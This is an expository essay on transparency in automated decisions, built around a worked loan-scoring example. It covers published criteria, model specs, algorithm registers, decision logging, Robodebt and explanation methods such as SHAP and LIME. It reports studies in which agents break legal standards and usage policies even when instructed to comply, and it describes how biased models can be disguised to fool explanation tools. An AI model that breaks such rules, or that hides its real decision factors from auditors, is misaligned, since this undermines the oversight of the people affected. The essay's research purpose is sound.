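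A statement of the target should name the outcome in the training data, not the goal behind it. For example, it should say "cost of care", which an organisation can record, rather than "health need". Likewise, a lender should not write that its model predicts "creditworthiness" if the model predicts whether people fall three months behind on repayments.

### Criteria that people set and criteria that a model learns

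Only the weights in the lender's table came from training. The formula is short enough that the lender can read the learned weights and publish them.

If the lender replaced the formula with a large neural network, it could still state the target, the inputs, the threshold and the rules for review, because people chose them. An auditor could compare that statement with the code and the lender's records. But the lender could no longer state how much a missed payment lowers an applicant's score, because the effect might depend on every other input. It could estimate the effect with tests, or with methods that attribute a score to individual inputs, but an estimate that holds for the tested applicants may be wrong for others.

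The council in the UK guidance uses both kinds of criteria. One model applies the admissions rules and is designed, among other things, to keep children's travel times short. A second model, a proprietary deep neural network, estimates those times. The council can state with certainty that travel time counts, but it can't explain how the network produced an estimate of 24 minutes for a particular child. A parent whose child just missed a place might accept the rule but still need to challenge the estimate.

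Lists of forbidden factors have a similar weakness. A lender may truthfully state that its network never receives an applicant's ethnicity, but ethnicity could still influence the decision, because a postcode or shopping history may carry much of the same information.

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that developers have no excuse for failing to state a system's goals, its assumptions and the grounds for judging it fit for purpose, since somebody decided what it was for and made that judgement. Kroll wants policy to require this disclosure instead of an explanation for each output. His example is a credit model that learns to use the quality of a borrower's clothing, which correlates with income but doesn't make anyone creditworthy. A lender that validated such a model properly would reject it.

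Kroll also describes how engineers in safety-critical fields start from invariants, properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control always moves the correct surface of the aircraft. The lender could adopt the invariant that an extra missed payment never raises a score. It could restrict training to models that satisfy this rule, or search for violations. An invariant doesn't reveal the network's full criteria, but it gives applicants one definite statement about them. A search that finds no violations is weaker evidence than a restriction built into the model, because the lender can't test every possible applicant.

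### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should avoid this gap between stated and learned criteria in high-stakes decisions by using inherently interpretable models, such as short rule lists or scorecards, whose criteria people can read from the model itself.

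She first argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model in every case, it would do the same job and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90 per cent of people, the other 10 per cent receive a false account, and nobody can tell which group they are in. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its stated criteria are the ones it actually uses.

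One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some US courts use and whose formula is secret. The list also makes it obvious that it treats young men differently from young women, so a defendant can object to that.

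Many developers expect interpretable models to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for data whose features already have a clear meaning, such as income or the number of prior offences. Her theoretical argument concerns the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. If L(f) is the error of a model f, and f\* is the best model available, the set contains every model for which

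L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε

where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the developer is willing to accept. When outcomes are noisy, as loan defaults are, many quite different models can do about equally well. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. But "likely" is not a guarantee, so a developer has to check with the data at hand.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compares seven kinds of additive model, which calculate each factor's contribution separately and add up the results, with seven commonly used machine learning models. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across 20 tabular data sets and 68,500 training runs.

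More recent opaque models may again be more accurate than transparent ones. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It outperformed earlier leading methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Those methods were mostly opaque as well, so the result doesn't show how much less accurate a good scorecard would be than TabPFN. But a lender can't assume that a tie found in an older comparison still holds.

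Rudin's case is weaker for images, sound and free text. A pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a short scorecard with pixels as factors. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but there is no comparably readable substitute for a large language model.

A lender can sensibly choose between an interpretable model and a neural network by training both on its own records and comparing their errors. If the network makes four fewer mistakes per thousand applicants, the lender has to decide whether avoiding those mistakes is worth losing the ability to tell everyone the exact rule. An interpretable model also does not correct a bad target. A readable scorecard that predicted health care costs would still have underestimated the needs of Black patients.

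### Behaviour specifications and system prompts

Developers of language models can publish what they want a model to do, although they can't publish a readable rule that generates its answers. A behaviour specification, or model spec, describes the intended behaviour of a developer's models in general, while a system prompt gives standing instructions for a particular product. Chan writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that system prompts usually include operational details such as the available tools, whereas specs are mainly for human readers, and a model may not have access to the spec when it answers.

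Suppose the lender uses a language model to read the letters that applicants attach. Its system prompt might contain instructions to ignore nationality and to refer anyone who mentions a serious illness to an officer. Publishing the prompt would show applicants what the lender asked for, but not whether the model ignored nationality.

Specs differ in how fully they state the decision procedure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, in which models should follow the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The document also has a preamble about the company's goals, which OpenAI does not intend as direct instructions to the model, so a reader looking for criteria has to separate the goals from the instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's published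 principles for leaving the model to balance competing values, which meant readers couldn't tell what Anthropic intended when those values conflicted. That assessment predates the constitution Anthropic published in 2026.

Several groups have tested how closely models follow these documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 20 test prompts for each statement in three companies' specs, and had other models judge the responses. It also tested whether each company's model met the company's spec when judged by the company's own model. Anthropic scored about 82 per cent, OpenAI 76 and Google 64. The Google figure deserves less weight because the rules came from Sparrow, an older research chatbot, and Chan considers it unclear whether they still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

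Some of the failures came from the wording of OpenAI's spec. Under this spec, models were to help prevent imminent harm, but to give disclaimers and generic advice instead of detailed instructions. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a badly written criterion rather than bad behaviour. A low score is therefore a reason to read the responses before blaming the model.

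In March 2026, OpenAI published its own results in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one prompt, the developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response from 1 to 7, and only a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

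Part of the rise is unsurprising, because OpenAI has changed the Model Spec since it trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also caution that the prompts cover everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model, and that the scores don't weight failures by importance. Breaking a rule about tone counts the same as breaking a rule about self-harm.

OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec less often in harder cases. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. They then used a majority vote of three judge models to check five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five passed on 76.1 per cent of requests in a random sample, but on only 17.9 per cent of requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another.

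Zhang and colleagues were most interested in requests on which all five models failed. These made up 1.1 per cent of the random sample and 5.1 per cent of the high-disagreement sample. When five models respond in very different ways and none of the responses is acceptable, the spec may contradict itself, and a closer reading did reveal conflicting principles. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, often because they interpreted the same wording differently. A spec leaves much more room for dispute than a numerical criterion, such as whether 340 is below 360.

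Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can depart further from written rules. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports that instructions to comply raised agents' average rate of legal compliance only from 31 to 44 per cent. The best model reached 70 per cent. All 16 models sometimes did things that their developers' usage policies prohibit, from 2 per cent of runs for Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3. Every scenario involved something the policies prohibit, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work. Usage policies are also written mainly for customers, and a developer may never have trained the model on them.

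A published spec or system prompt is therefore good evidence of what a developer or deployer intended, but weak evidence of what the model does. Chan proposes that developers publish test results for each behaviour in the spec, report on adherence after release and describe significant violations. He acknowledges that pressure to show good results might lead developers to make their specs vaguer or leave out the difficult parts. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the published system prompt is the one in use, though a signature from the hardware could eventually let them check.

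The lender can test the model without waiting for its supplier by submitting pairs of letters that differ only in nationality. It can then publish how often the model treats the two letters differently, along with the prompt that instructs the model not to do so.

### Public registers of algorithms

A statement of criteria is of little use if affected people don't know it exists or where to find it. Some governments therefore collect such statements in a public register. The UK introduced its recording standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in phases from March 2024. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, or that deal directly with the public.

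The number of published records has grown quickly. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 in May 2025, and the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 by April 2026. Visitors to the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* can filter by 37 organisations, including the Home Office, the tax authority, several councils and West Midlands Police. The entries range from a supercomputer for weather forecasts to a Camden Council tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent.

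The number of records doesn't measure how many tools are in use. By the end of 2025, government departments had met a commitment to publish records for all in-scope tools they had identified by that March. The commitment did not include the public bodies attached to departments, and a tool that a department overlooked would not appear. Councils and police forces take part voluntarily. The register doesn't cover private lenders, so the refused applicant would find nothing there.

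Records can also be incomplete, because the guidance lets public bodies withhold some fields, preferably with a brief reason, and give only general information about how a tool works. In 2025 the UK government still planned to assess whether the records were achieving what it had hoped.

Australia's experience shows why that assessment matters. Since February 2025, its government has required departments and agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little information. A legal duty to publish can produce many documents that are of no use to a person who receives a refusal.

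### When published criteria invite gaming

Organisations often object that people will exploit any criteria they publish. Gaming is a real danger when people can change a factor with little effort or expense, the change doesn't alter what the factor is supposed to indicate, and the organisation can't easily check.

Fraud detection often meets all three conditions. If a tax authority published the exact combination of entries that triggers an investigation, a dishonest taxpayer could avoid that combination and keep cheating. The UK register includes a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. A garage that knew exactly what triggers a visit could avoid those triggers without testing cars any better.

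Even then, the organisation rarely needs to keep everything secret. The UK government advises public bodies to limit technical detail in such cases, but suggests that they may still safely publish how staff use the tool. An auditor can see the triggers in confidence. The government also calls obscurity a weak defence against cyber attacks, since a tool that becomes vulnerable when people read a general description probably has faults that need fixing.

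The lender has a much weaker case for secrecy. Applicants can't undo a missed payment, and the lender can check income against payslips. The debt ratio is easier to change. An applicant who reduces it from 35 to 25 per cent gains 20 points, reaches 360 and gets the loan. Hiding debt for a week is gaming in Cofone and Strandburg's narrow sense, but paying it off isn't. The lender can respond to hidden debt by using the average ratio over the past year, and can publish that rule too.

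People should be free to pay off debts, keep up with their bills and choose when to apply. Vredenburgh's right to explanation protects this kind of planning. Secrecy would hinder honest applicants more than organised fraudsters, who could submit many applications and compare the results.

Some factors are easy to game because they are poor criteria. If Kroll's hypothetical lender announced that it scored clothing, applicants would borrow suits. Keeping the rule secret would preserve its predictive value for a while, but applicants would still be denied loans over something that doesn't affect whether they repay. The lender should replace clothing with a factor that would still predict repayment once published.

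## Recording the input data behind each decision

If its input data is wrong, a lender can publish good criteria, apply them exactly, and still refuse someone who qualifies. In the loan example, the criteria are sound, and a faithful explanation would give the missed payment as the reason for the refusal. But the missed payment belongs to another person, and without it the applicant's score is 390, which is enough for approval.

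The applicant is the person most likely to notice an error, since nobody at the lender knows which bills they paid, but they need to see the values the lender used. The lender has to save these values when it makes the decision, because its sources keep changing. If it checks the credit file again a year later, the entry may be gone, and the lender would no longer be able to tell why the score was 340.

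### One record, field by field

A record of the refusal might look like this. The details are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Value | Source, date or method |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | Payslips from the applicant, 2 March |
| Missed payments | 1 | Credit bureau file, retrieved 9 March; phone bill from the previous August; bureau matched the file by name and date of birth |
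| Total debt | €14,000 | Same bureau file |
| Debt ratio | 35 per cent | Derived: total debt divided by income |
| Model version | Scorecard 3.2 | In use since 1 January |
| Threshold | 360, with review from 330 | Lending policy of 1 January |
| Output | 340 | Calculated 9 March, 10:42 |
| Human action | Refusal upheld | Named loan officer, 10 March, with the officer's reason and the documents they opened |

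An applicant who saw only a "1" beside "missed payments" would know that something was wrong, but not whom to contact. With the source and date, they can see that the entry concerns a phone bill and came from the bureau, which matched the file on two details that another person could share.

The lender should record the inputs and method used to calculate each derived value, because one error can affect a score twice. Suppose the payslips actually showed €44,000. Correcting only the income raises the score to 356, which is still too low for approval. But the debt ratio also depends on income and falls to 31.8 per cent, so the correct score is about 362 and the applicant gets the loan. When software fills in a missing value, such as by replacing an empty debt ratio with zero, the lender should save both the empty field and the value the model received.

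The human action is the field organisations most easily leave vague. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they need evidence of the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. Such a log could show that the officer clicked "uphold" at 9:15, but not whether they had opened the credit file.

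### Language models and agents

Creel's run transparency, knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, is much harder to achieve when the input is text from many places. Suppose the lender's language model, which reads applicants' letters, becomes an agent that can also search the web to verify their employers. For each case, the lender would have to save:

- the system prompt in full, since a version number is useless if nobody kept the old text
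- the user's message, its attachments and any earlier conversation that the model received
- the text of each document that the agent retrieved, because a web page can change after the agent reads it
- each tool call and its result, such as a search query and the list that came back
- the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses among possible next words
- the answer, and any action that the agent took

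The agent might open the website of a bankrupt firm with the same name as the applicant's employer. This would be the same kind of error as the stranger's missed payment, and only the saved page would reveal it. The EU's AI Act covers this case because its definition of input data includes both data that someone provides to a system and data that the system "directly acquired".

A deployer that uses a supplier's model over the internet can log what it sent and received, but the supplier may have added instructions or shortened a long conversation before the model processed it. The deployer's contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose such changes or keep a matching record.

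### Correcting an input and running the decision again

With the record above, the lender can remove the missed payment and apply scorecard 3.2 again. If the new score reaches the threshold, the lender should reopen the application, because correcting the file doesn't reverse the refusal. It should also tell the bureau about the false entry, or the same error will appear in the applicant's next application.

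A second run shows that an input changed the outcome, but not why the model gives that input so much weight. The model learned that weight from its training data, so this applicant's record cannot explain it.

Running a language model again on the same input may not reproduce the original answer. These models usually choose each word, or fragment of a word, partly by chance. A deployer can often switch this off, so that the model always takes the likeliest option, but small differences in the calculations can remain. Computers round the results of sums, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A supplier's servers may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference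 can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

The saved answer therefore remains the evidence of what happened. To check whether an input mattered, the lender can run the case a hundred times with it and a hundred times without it, and compare how often the model recommends refusal. When testing an agent, the lender should supply the saved search results instead of letting the agent search again, because the results may have changed since the decision. The lender can't run these tests once the supplier has withdrawn the model, unless it has its own copy.

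### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian debt algorithm that Vredenburgh discusses, shows how much harm a wrongly derived input can do. It was a fixed calculation with no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method and the inquiry's findings.

The welfare agency took a person's annual employment income from the tax office, averaged it by fortnight, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

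A hypothetical worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The annual income is A$13,000, so the average over 26 fortnights is A$500. The calculation therefore attributes A$500 of undeclared income to each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. The tax figure and the worker's reports are accurate, and only the undeclared income that the agency derived from them is false.

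The Royal Commission found the system flawed from the start. Its results were often inaccurate, and it did not calculate income the way social security law required. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people told the court of serious anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he did not owe. The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and paid a further A$112 million in the settlement, including legal costs.

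A record marking the A$500 as "annual income divided by 26" would have let recipients see the mistake. Proving it would still have been hard for some, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year and they needed evidence of their pay from five or more years earlier. People who could supply payslips or bank statements might have their debts assessed on actual earnings, while those who couldn't were left with the average. A right to correct errors in the data is a weak protection if the organisation can act on its own guess until the affected person disproves it. The agency should have had to confirm fortnightly earnings before it demanded money.

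Oversight bodies also lacked information. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet in 2015 did not disclose the averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system in 2017 and concluded that it complied with law and policy, and the system ran until 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Outside investigators need access to the decision records themselves, not only an agency's description of them.

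### Legal duties in December 2026

In the European Union, the refused applicant can already demand to see and correct the data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people can obtain a copy of the personal data that an organisation is processing about them. If they did not supply the data themselves, the organisation must also give any available information about the source. It normally has one month to respond. People can have inaccurate data corrected, and while the organisation checks a disputed entry, they can ask it to restrict its use of that entry. (The GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions concerns reasons more than records.)

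An access request only covers data that the organisation still has. If the lender deletes the bureau file after calculating the score, it may have nothing to show. Logging rules could fill this gap, and the AI Act contains some for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

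These logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which, as the National Law Review notes, include those for credit assessment. For AI in products subject to EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that launches its model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside the logging rules indefinitely.

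Even when the rules apply, they may not guarantee the applicant a usable record. Article 12 calls for logging events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It lists input data as a minimum entry only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, and only when a search produced a match. A lender could therefore argue that logging scores, times and error messages is enough. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects the same article with a log of each use of the model, which lets developers identify the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Lenders would do better to follow this reading, because nobody can trace a refusal to a false entry in the input data from the score alone.

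Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Another person's missed payment would arguably meet the relevance requirement, since missed payments are relevant to credit. The duty to keep personal data accurate comes from the GDPR.

### The costs of keeping records

Six months is a short time to keep the record of a loan decision. The applicant may learn of a false entry only when a second lender refuses them a year later, so the first lender should keep its record for as long as someone can still challenge the decision. The lender also has to be able to find the record. IAPP reports that mid-market companies usually have retention policies, but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

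Storing the data longer also prolongs a privacy risk. An applicant's letter may describe an illness or a divorce, and a store of such letters attracts thieves and curious staff. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. The lender can limit access, log who opens each record and delete letters earlier than figures. It could also replace a letter with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the text. An auditor could use the fingerprint to confirm that a copy is genuine, but could not recover the letter's contents if no copy survived.

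Records can also contain other people's data, such as a partner's income or the name of an employer's manager. The GDPR allows an organisation to withhold parts of a copy if disclosing them would harm other people's rights. In the loan case, the lender can show the applicant the date and amount of the stranger's missed payment and the name of the phone company, which is enough to dispute the entry, without revealing the stranger's address or other debts. An auditor investigating how the bureau mixed up the two files would need to see both. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) similarly treats transparency for users and affected persons separately from auditability.

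Storage is a minor problem for a scorecard but a larger one for agents. A million loan records of about a kilobyte each take up about one gigabyte. If an agent takes 50 steps on each case and sends the model 400 kilobytes of text at every step, saving each step in full takes 20 megabytes per case, or 20 terabytes for a million cases. Much of that text repeats from one step to the next, so the lender can save each document once and refer to it afterwards. Saving only a sample of cases would take even less space and may be enough to monitor error rates, but applicants outside the sample would have no record to check.

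## Giving a person the reasons for a decision

Even with a correct record and a published formula, the applicant still has to work out why the score came to 340. The lender can easily explain this when the formula is so short. If the lender used a neural network, it would need a post-hoc explanation, which it would get by studying how the network's output changes as the input changes.

Two kinds of explanation are common for predictive models. Feature attribution divides a score among the factors that went into it. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the record that would have led to a different decision. The loan formula is a good example for both because anyone can check the results by hand.

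### Dividing the score among the factors

Attribution starts by comparing the refused applicant with the lender's average applicant. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 45 thousand euros, 0.2 missed payments and a debt ratio of 30 per cent. The average score is then 300 + 180 − 10 − 60 = 410, and the refused applicant is 70 points below it. Attribution divides those 70 points among the three factors.

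The usual way of doing this comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. Here the factors take the place of the people. The calculation starts with the average record, replaces its values one at a time with the refused applicant's, and notes how far the score moves each time. The movement can depend on the order, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. The Shapley value of factor i is

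φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every group S of factors that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score of a record with the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and average values for the rest. The last bracket is the change in score from adding factor i to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

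For missed payments, S can be empty or contain income, debt ratio, or both. The four mixed records score 410, 390, 400 and 380. Adding the missed payment lowers each score by 40 points, to 370, 350, 360 and 340. The four fractions, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, add up to 1, so the Shapley value is −40. The same calculation gives −20 for income and −10 for debt ratio, and 410 − 20 − 40 − 10 = 340.

The order in which factors are added matters only when they interact, so for a plain sum the lender could have multiplied each weight by the gap from the average. Suppose the model took off another 30 points from anyone with both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 33 per cent, so that the applicant scored 310. If the missed payment is added first, it lowers the score by 40 points and the debt ratio lowers it by another 40. If the debt ratio is added first, it lowers the score by 10 points and the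 missed payment lowers it by another 70. Shapley's method averages the two orders, which gives 55 points for the missed payment and 25 for the debt ratio. This splits the extra 30 points equally, which is a reasonable convention, but the model has no rule that attributes half of the penalty to each factor.

An exact calculation needs the model's score for every mixed record, which means 8 scores for three factors, 64 for six and over a billion for thirty. SHAP, the best-known software, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore often uses only a sample of these records.

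The choice of comparison group can change the reasons. Suppose applicants who only just pass have an average income of 30 thousand euros, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 29 per cent, which gives a score of 362. Compared with them, the refused applicant gains 40 points for income, loses 50 for the missed payment and loses 12 for the debt ratio. These numbers also add up to exactly 340, but income, previously the second most important reason for the low score, is now a strength. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which applies Shapley values to credit refusals, warns that an exact sum doesn't show that the comparison was appropriate. The paper's method replaces related fields together, so that mixed records stay realistic within each group. But if the group for credit cards gets the largest share, the lender still can't tell whether to name a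 high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

### Fitting a simple formula around one applicant

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, approximates the complicated model near one applicant with a weighted sum. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how it works. The software:

1. makes many altered copies of the applicant's record by adding random noise to the values
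2. runs every copy through the model and notes the output
3. gives more weight to copies that are close to the real record
4. finds the short weighted sum that best reproduces those outputs, and reports its weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its closeness to the real record, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of factors in g. LIME's developers chose the closeness measure and the penalty by rule of thumb. SHAP has a version that solves the same kind of problem, but it takes these settings from Shapley's theory.

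LIME would return weights of 4, −50 and −2 for the loan formula in its original units. These weights measure how a small change in each factor would affect the score of an applicant like this one, not how many points this applicant lost. Someone with no missed payments would also get a weight of −50 for missed payments.

### Describing what would have changed the outcome

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what changes would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation gives the values of the variables that led to a score, and other values that would have changed the score if everything else had stayed the same. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to understand the model.

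The refused applicant needs 20 more points. Either an income of 45,000 euros or a debt ratio of 25 per cent would be enough. Without the missed payment, the score would be 390.

| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Shapley value | Single change that leads to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 40 | 45 | −20 | 45 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −40 | 0 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 35 | 30 | −10 | 25 |

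The last two columns of the table differ because Shapley values explain the gap between this applicant's score and the average, while counterfactuals concern the gap between the score and the threshold. The debt ratio contributed least to the low score, yet paying off debt may be the easiest way to get the loan. Reducing the ratio to the average of 30 would not be enough, because it would raise the score to only 350. The missed payment contributed most, but the applicant can't change it if the record is correct.

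Software finds counterfactuals by searching for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real record, y′ is the score the person needs, and d measures the distance between the records. The search raises λ until the new score is close enough to y′. Everything then depends on how the lender measures distance. If it counts raw units, the missed payment is a change of 1, against 5 for income and 10 for the debt ratio. Left to itself, the search would do even better with 0.6 of a missed payment, which gives exactly 360 and means nothing.

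Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Race could only be 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced it to be 0 or 1, one suggestion included an earlier grade average of −1.6. As a sensible first choice, they recommend dividing each change by the factor's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the middle value:

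d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10 for income and 5 for the debt ratio, raising income by 5 counts as a change of 0.5 and cutting the debt ratio by 10 counts as a change of 2, so the income change is smaller. If the MADs are 5 and 20 instead, the changes are 1 and 0.5, so the debt ratio change is smaller. The formula doesn't work for missed payments if the average is 0.2, because at least four in five applicants then have none, which makes the MAD zero and the formula divide by zero. The lender then has to decide how big a change one missed payment is.

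The three candidates in the table are only some of many. For example, an income of 42 with a debt ratio of 29 also gives 360. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several, taking into account what they can change. A lender that gives only one can pick the one that is hardest to dispute, for example by telling the applicant to earn more and not mentioning the stranger's phone bill.

Holding everything else constant can also produce bad advice. For example, a higher income lowers the debt ratio, so with the same €14,000 of debt, the applicant would reach 360 at an income of about €43,600, not €45,000. Wachter and colleagues avoid modelling such links because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, but that reason doesn't apply to a lender that calculated the ratio itself.

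Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination. With the rescaled distance, the law school network's counterfactuals for two Black students included changing their race to white, which is evidence that its predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for three white students, from the same network, changed only their exam scores, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

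### When explanations disagree

The loan formula makes these methods look better than they are, because their explanations can be compared with a correct answer. With a neural network, the lender usually has only the explanations, and different methods often produce different ones.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

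Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four data sets. For a neural network that predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants from seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 factors, and more still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both used the same predefined regions of the picture.

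In one study, 25 academics and practitioners chose which of several conflicting explanations to rely on. They picked SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory, was more recent, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. Among the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, half used a personal rule of thumb, about a third had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were to the model. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is risky, because it filters out the surprising explanations that might reveal a fault in the model.

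Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For an applicant with an income of 30 thousand euros, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 30 per cent, LIME's largest weight is −50, for missed payments, while the Shapley values include −60 for income and +10 for the clean payment record. Both describe the formula correctly, but only the Shapley values belong in a refusal letter, because missed payments can't be the main reason for refusing someone who has none. A lender therefore has to decide what counts as a reason before it chooses a method.

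### Explanations that hide the real factor

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could make LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations. They built models that classified criminal defendants and community crime rates purely by race, and German loan applicants purely by gender. They then disguised the models so that the explanations would point to a harmless factor.

| Data set | Cases where LIME put the harmless factor first | Cases where SHAP no longer put race or gender first |
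|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The models disguised from LIME made exactly the same decisions on real test cases as the openly biased ones, but those disguised from SHAP made different decisions in 9 to 25 per cent of cases. The disguise was also less effective against SHAP when it used two harmless factors, though race still dropped from first place in about two-thirds of cases.

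The disguise works because both methods test a model on artificial records, which often look unlike any real person's. It doesn't affect the record of actual decisions. A table of outcomes by race would have exposed the models that looked fair under LIME, since they treated every member of a group the same way. Wachter and colleagues also expect large statistical comparisons to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. An auditor should therefore ask for outcomes by group, and treat explanations that show no bias as weak evidence of fairness.

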